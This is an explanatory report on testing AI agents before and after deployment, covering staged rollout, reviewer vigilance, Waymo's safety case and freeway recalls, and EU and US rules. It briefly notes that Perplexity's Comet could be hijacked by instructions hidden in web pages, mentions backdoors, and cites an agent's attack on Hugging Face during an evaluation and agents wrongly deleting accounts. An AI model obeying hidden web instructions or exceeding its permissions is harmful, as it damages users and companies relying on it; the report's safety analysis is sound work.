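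How far back in testing an agent should go depends on what has changed. A new model should return to the sandbox, because it may make different mistakes from the old one. If the company adds a tool for changing hotel bookings, it could test hotel requests from the first stage and rerun a sample of the others, in case the tool confuses the agent on those too. If travel agents start using a service built for individual customers, the agent could first process their requests without its actions taking effect, since the earlier evidence came from different people.

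An agent can also get worse without the company changing it. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because the databases and tools an agent relies on change. They also want deployment decisions to take incident reports into account.

The company should decide in advance what kind of failure sends the agent back. About 1.4 of agent B's wrongful deletions get past the clerks each week. The company could set its software to suspend the agent's deletion permission if customers report six in one week. Chance alone would cause that about once in six years, so a suspension would probably mean something had changed.

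### When reviewers stop checking

All these figures assume that clerks catch 90% of wrongful deletions, but they may not sustain that rate. Kasneci and Kasneci cite experiments in which people often accepted incorrect recommendations from an AI system. Explaining the recommendations did not reliably help people judge when to trust them. Human review also declined at the software company that set out to double its output with AI. Automated reviewers took over some of that work, so the decline may not reflect misplaced trust.

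Deletions are hard to review. The clerks see about 202 proposed deletions a day, and 200 are correct. A tired clerk who approved everything would be right 99% of the time and might not hear about a mistake for weeks. If the clerks caught 50% of wrongful deletions instead of 90%, one a day would get through and about 18 customers a year would permanently lose their accounts. The safety case's claim of fewer than ten such losses a year holds only if clerks catch more than about 73% of wrongful deletions.

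The company should therefore keep planting mistakes after launch, with software that blocks the planted deletions if a clerk approves them. It can also make careless approval harder. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that reviewers justify a decision in their own words, and that the interface force them to stop and think before a high-impact action. These steps take time, so the company should save them for deletions. Clerks who had to justify every $5 refund would probably start pasting in the same sentence.

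### Who accepts the remaining risk

Even if every safeguard works, three or four customers a year will lose their accounts. A person or committee with the authority to refuse the launch should decide whether to accept that risk on the company's behalf, sign the safety case before release, and be told about every later failure. This shouldn't be a manager whose bonus depends on the launch. The customers bear the risk without agreeing to it, so the company should also decide beforehand how it will compensate them.

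At Waymo, a Safety Framework Steering Committee and a Safety Board take part in the decision. Their task is to keep the remaining risk within targets that Waymo set in advance. Both are internal bodies, but regulators can overrule the company, as California's did in November 2026.

### How Waymo decides that its cars are ready

Waymo offers driverless cars in 15 American cities. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes how the company expands in stages, with trials on closed courses and then phased testing on public roads. In its safety case, Waymo claims "absence of unreasonable risk", the car industry's usual definition of safety, for a stated use that covers a particular combination of software, hardware, vehicle, location and number of cars.

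For the evidence, Favarò and colleagues list twelve criteria that Waymo uses to review each new version. Waymo (2026) still referred to this list in September as the standard for deployment. Six of the twelve are:

| Criterion | How Waymo assesses it |
|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | It compares the car's response to other road users' dangerous actions with a behavioural benchmark, such as a model of a sober, attentive driver |
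| Predicted collisions | It compares predicted crashes per million miles, at each level of severity, with a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | It compares the rate of improper stops, slowdowns and stranded cars with targets |
| Rules of the road | It requires minimum scores in groups of scenarios and compares the rates of certain violations with targets |
| High-severity events | It tests foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury and considers how often new ones come to light |
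| Cybersecurity | It considers how difficult an attack would be and how much harm it could do |

Waymo can't wait for enough real crashes to compare a new version with human drivers, so it predicts the crash rate from collisions and near-collisions in testing and past driving, and from simulations of how events could have turned out. The criterion for high-severity events addresses dangers nobody has listed. If testers keep discovering new situations that could cause serious injury, there are probably many more to find.

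Once the cars are on the road, Waymo compares their record with its predictions. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) described this monitoring as a check on whether the cars meet the metrics the company based its approval on.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets with the criteria. They argue that the industry and regulators first have to agree on which measures to use, and they point to other papers for some of Waymo's targets. But an outsider who reads the criteria can't tell how good a score has to be, how close a particular version came to failing, or whether Waymo has ever relaxed a target.

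The decision also relies heavily on judgement. Favarò and colleagues write that nobody can yet combine all the risks of such a complex system into one figure, so Waymo considers the twelve results, some of them qualitative, together. This is more honest than reporting a false total, but it allows a committee under commercial pressure to excuse a weak result on one criterion because of strong results on the others.

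Waymo argues in part that each new version will be free of unreasonable risk if the company applies its safety framework rigorously. Evidence that Waymo followed the framework's procedures supports that conclusion only if those procedures catch the dangers that matter.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars have a very good safety record on city streets. By June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The rate of crashes causing any injury was 82% lower, at 0.67 per million miles compared with 3.77. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

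Waymo's researchers had to adjust the figures for human drivers to make the comparison fair. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate, because an estimated 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without that second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. They did not correct the serious-injury figures for underreporting.

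The distance is close to 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driving that far without a death would show a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. But Waymo's headline comparison groups deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't settle whether the company's death rate is that low. Nearly all the evidence also comes from cars that were already carrying the public, so Waymo had to approve its first driverless rides with much less.

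A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by insurers, supports the general finding. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that in four cities the cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than people, counting crashes that would normally be reported to the police. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), the reduction was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars crashed slightly more often than people, although the sample there was small.

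The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports two limits of the study, which covered about 50 million miles of Waymo's driving. The cars often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury in a crash. During the study period, they also didn't use freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen. Waymo's own comparison also leaves out freeways.

### The freeway recalls

Waymo had extended its service to freeways by 2026. It says it reviews every major expansion, so freeway driving presumably passed the review. In May it paused freeway rides in several cities to improve how its cars handled construction zones. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars in June because their software could fail to recognise construction zones and closed ramps on freeways.

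The problem came back after freeway rides resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. Three cars drove into the same active construction zone near San Francisco. Another briefly used the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic.

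On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo off the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the department as saying the cars had entered a construction zone despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo then stopped using freeways in its other cities too, and on November 19 it filed a new recall covering 4,488 cars.

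None of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they wouldn't have affected Waymo's crash figures even if those figures had included freeways. But a car among road workers can easily kill someone, and a measure that counts only injuries misses the danger until someone is hurt. Waymo's criteria do cover road rules and high-severity situations. Either its tests included too few closed lanes or it accepted weak evidence that its earlier fix had worked, but the published documents don't show which.

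Human drivers also enter closed lanes, and without knowing how many miles Waymo's cars drove on freeways, nobody outside the company can tell whether they did so more often. But human drivers make such mistakes separately, while Waymo's cars share software, so if one misreads a closure, others may misread it in the same way.

Other repairs made after incidents may also have failed. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the federal road safety agency is investigating whether a software update in late 2025 stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after Waymo installed the update. A developer should therefore retest a repaired system on the situations that caused the recall, and on variations of them, before restoring the permission.

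Waymo had no finished software fix for closed lanes when it filed the November recall, so it kept its cars off freeways as an interim remedy. This removed the danger immediately and required no new evidence about how well the cars drive. The cars still serve city streets, where their record is strong. To return to California's freeways, Waymo must give the state enough evidence that the cars can detect construction zones and emergency vehicles and respond safely.

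## What testing do laws and agreements require?

Companies need California's permission to run driverless cars on public roads, so the state could order Waymo off its freeways. Waymo doesn't need any authority's approval for its customer-service agent, and as of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor the new American state laws on AI require it to test the agent before launch. The laws that deal with testing cover either particular uses, such as hiring, or the developers of the most powerful models. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most risk management for general-purpose AI was still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to make some practices law.

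### The EU's test for high-risk systems

The AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has demanding rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification, hiring or credit scoring. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety check under EU law.

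Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the developer (the "provider") to test a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service. The provider must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. It must also consider foreseeable misuse and judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and overall.

Article 9 of the Act lets the provider choose both the limit on errors and the level of confidence. Suppose the company adapts its agent to screen job applicants, which is a high-risk use, and decides that the agent may wrongly reject at most 1% of qualified people. By the rule of three, a test on 300 qualified applicants with no wrong rejections would support that limit with 95% confidence. If the company chose a limit of 5%, it would need to test only 60 qualified applicants. A regulator could later decide that 5% was too lax,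 but by then the agent would have been rejecting people for some time.

Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The system must withstand faults and inputs that an attacker has designed to cause mistakes. The Act therefore covers more than the success rate, but it doesn't prescribe how to measure any of these properties. The provider must state the system's accuracy and the metric used in the instructions. One provider might report the average over single runs and another the share of tasks its agent solves every time, so a buyer could not compare the two figures.

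### Who checks, and from when

Under Article 43, most providers will check their own compliance. No outside body is involved for any Annex III use except biometrics, so the company would write the tests for its hiring agent, choose the pass mark and grade the results. A biometric system must be assessed by a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products, unless the provider has fully applied official technical standards.

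A provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". If a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This distinction is difficult to apply to an agent whose behaviour shifts over time in unplanned ways. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable changes in behaviour cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. It advises providers to start by making a complete list of the agent's external actions, the data it handles, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

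None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Those for Annex III uses were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reason is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

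Systems already in use have even longer to comply. If the company puts its hiring agent into service in November 2027, the duties will apply only once it makes a significant change to the agent's design. Replacing the model would probably count, but rewording the prompt might not. But high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if nobody changes them.

Chapter XII of the EU AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for providers that break the rules. For small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two, so a firm with a turnover of €10 million would pay at most €300,000. National authorities will handle most cases, but the Commission's AI Office generally supervises systems whose makers also developed the underlying model, such as an OpenAI agent running on an OpenAI model.

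### Why the customer-service agent falls outside

The European Commission considers the existing rules for AI systems and models broad enough to cover AI agents, and does not treat agents as a separate category. Whether an agent is high-risk therefore depends on what it is for. The law firm Arthur Cox, summarising the Commission's draft *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, explains that a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose matches none of the listed uses. The Commission took comments on the draft until July 2026.

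Annex III doesn't mention refunds, booking changes or account deletions, so the company could give its agent the power to delete accounts without doing the test in Article 9. From December 2027, however, it would need that test before launching an agent that only ranked CVs for a manager to read. There are reasons to cover CV ranking, since an unfair rejection can deprive someone of a job. But whether a use is on the list depends little on what an agent can do by itself, or on whether anyone can undo it.

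The product rules don't require this testing either. The July amendments define a safety component as one meant to prevent harm to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Parliament and Council add that systems intended only for convenience, automation or more efficient service do not have a safety function. The company must still tell customers that they are dealing with an AI system, and the Act forbids it to manipulate them in harmful ways, but neither rule requires the company to test how often the agent makes mistakes.

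### Tests of the model underneath

The company's agent probably runs on a general-purpose model, and the EU does require developers to test the most powerful ones. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, according to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

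Under Article 101, the Commission can fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose a fine solely because a developer refused to give it access to a model for evaluation. This is stronger than the rule for most high-risk systems, because the Commission can run its own tests.

However, Article 55 is about large-scale harm, and it covers the model without the company's tools and permissions. A developer could thoroughly test whether its model helps people make weapons and still not know how often the company's agent would delete the wrong account.

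### American state laws

In the United States, the binding rules come mainly from three states and apply to developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the two newer laws.

| Law | In force from | Main duties of large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
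| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and the results of risk assessments; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

California and New York both define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation.

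California's SB 53 mainly requires disclosure. Section 22757.12 of the state's Business and Professions Code requires a large developer to publish a report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The developer does the assessments under its own framework, so it decides what to test. It can comply by reporting that no outside evaluators took part, and no particular result prevents it from releasing the model.

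The law's supporters chose this approach deliberately. *California SB 53* (2025) states that the legislature wants more transparency and that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care. A California State Assembly analysis calls the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Another Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law left out the audits, but Illinois will require them starting in 2028.

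SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. If a deleted account costs $50,000, an agent would have to delete more than 20,000 accounts at once to cause that much damage. Even then, the law wouldn't cover the company, because it didn't develop the model. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller developers might one day need a law too, but its concern was still catastrophic risk.

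### Agreements with the White House

The federal government has relied mostly on voluntary arrangements. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 called for a framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out compulsory licensing, but developers may not feel free to refuse access. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) points out that the government used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

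Outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what result would delay a release. In early November, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

In September the White House added an accord in which AI companies made voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on January 31, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards. The accord could improve oversight of these six companies, but it doesn't cover the thousands of businesses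 that build agents on their models.

### Liability after the harm

A company with no duty to test its agent may still have to pay for the damage the agent does. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

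The suit will test whether a developer is liable for harm its agents do during an evaluation, before release. If California wins, developers will have a financial reason to contain and monitor their tests, even where no statute specifies how. If the state loses, other states may conclude that they need more specific laws. A final ruling could take years.

Businesses have already lost cases over AI systems simpler than agents. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for wrong information about fares that its chatbot had given a passenger. Five Princeton researchers cite the case in their *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) and warn that an airline's agent creates a legal risk if it approves a refund in three out of five identical attempts and denies it in the other two.

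The threat of a lawsuit gives the company some reason to test its agent, but less than the total harm would justify. A customer who loses a valuable account may sue, but few people will go to court over a $40 refund, and many won't know the agent made a mistake. If the agent wrongly refused 100 such refunds a day, customers would lose almost $1.5 million a year, and the company might never face a claim.

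### How medical devices and vehicles differ

Makers of medical devices usually need outside approval before they can sell them. In the EU, an independent organization called a notified body checks most devices above the lowest risk class. If one of these devices contains high-risk AI, the same assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. A hospital's diagnostic software may therefore need an outside assessment, while a hiring agent that affects just as many people needs only an assessment by its provider.

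The difference is smaller for cars. EU authorities approve each type of vehicle before sale, and the AI Act mostly leaves vehicles to that separate system. American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the federal safety agency can demand a recall later. But federal rules specify the tests and the results a car must achieve, so two carmakers that certify the same property have to meet the same minimum. By contrast, two providers that test hiring agents under Article 9 could use different tests and different pass marks.

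Rules can lag far behind a technology, as they have with driverless cars. Federal standards mostly cover a car's equipment and crash protection, not how well its software drives. California partly filled this gap by requiring permits, which it can suspend. A regulator with similar power over customer-service agents could suspend an agent's permission to delete accounts but still let it answer questions.

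The Princeton University researchers explain that aviation regulators also set reliability targets according to the harm a failure would cause, and aircraft systems have to meet them before they enter service. They cite a similar industrial standard, IEC 61508, under which the worse the result of a dangerous failure, the lower its permitted probability and the more rigorous the development must be. On that principle, the company might have to show that its agent sends a confusing email in fewer than 1 in 100 cases but deletes the wrong account in fewer than 1 in a million. None of the AI laws described here sets targets of this kind.

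### What developers disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* suggests that a company buying an agent, or the software to build one, will often find no published safety tests from its supplier to rely on. Staufer and colleagues found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents in the survey, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. The four products with safety evaluations of the agent itself were ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers had published benchmark results for the abilities of nine agents, but often nothing comparable for their safety.

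Thirteen of the 30 products were enterprise platforms, which a company might use to build a customer-service agent. Their developers disclosed the least. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight types of safety information on each product, such as risk evaluations, known incidents and whether the agent runs in a sandbox. They found nothing for 66% of the entries on enterprise platforms, compared with 44% for chat products. The enterprise developers mostly treated safety as a matter of data security and compliance, and left customers to set up safeguards.

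In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer criticizes many developers for publishing tests of the model but little about the agent built on it. Perplexity's Comet, which browses the web for its users, was among the most autonomous products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed. They found no safety evaluation of it as an agent, although security researchers had shown that attackers could hijack it with instructions hidden in web pages.

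Staufer and colleagues used public information and ran no tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 products. The survey ended on December 31, 2025, the day before SB 53 took effect. That law should lead to more reports on frontier models, but it doesn't require one for each agent that a business builds with them.

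### Standards for testing agents

Terms such as "appropriate" accuracy and "acceptable" risk will mean little in practice until people agree on how to measure them. In the EU, official technical standards are supposed to specify how. A provider that follows these standards can presume that it meets the corresponding parts of the Act.

A notified body has to list the kinds of AI it is qualified to assess. The new list of codes in the July amendments includes "Agentic AI" among the emerging technologies, because assessing agents may take special expertise. But notified bodies will never assess most of the agents that are high-risk under Annex III.

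In the United States, NIST is mainly responsible for this work, and its guidance on benchmarks is voluntary. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for advice on the security of AI agents, and the Princeton researchers replied in March 2026. The request listed three dangers: attacks, hidden backdoors, and harm from models that nobody has tampered with. The researchers focused on the third, arguing that an unreliable agent is a security problem even without an attacker. They add that NIST's existing security frameworks don't fully cover this problem.

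They ask NIST to standardise tests much like those in their own reliability study, check the quality of benchmarks, and write separate guidance for each industry. They repeat their advice that companies set minimum scores before deployment. They also want an incident-reporting system like aviation's, which lets staff report mistakes anonymously.

Repeated runs and reworded instructions are sensible tests, but the study's two benchmarks are too little evidence to set a minimum score for every customer-service agent. Separate guidance for each industry would partly solve this, since a standard for airlines could use airlines' own cases and costs.

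NIST can't force a company to follow such a standard, but the standard could still matter in court. A customer's lawyer could ask why the company skipped a test that careful firms in its industry routinely ran.
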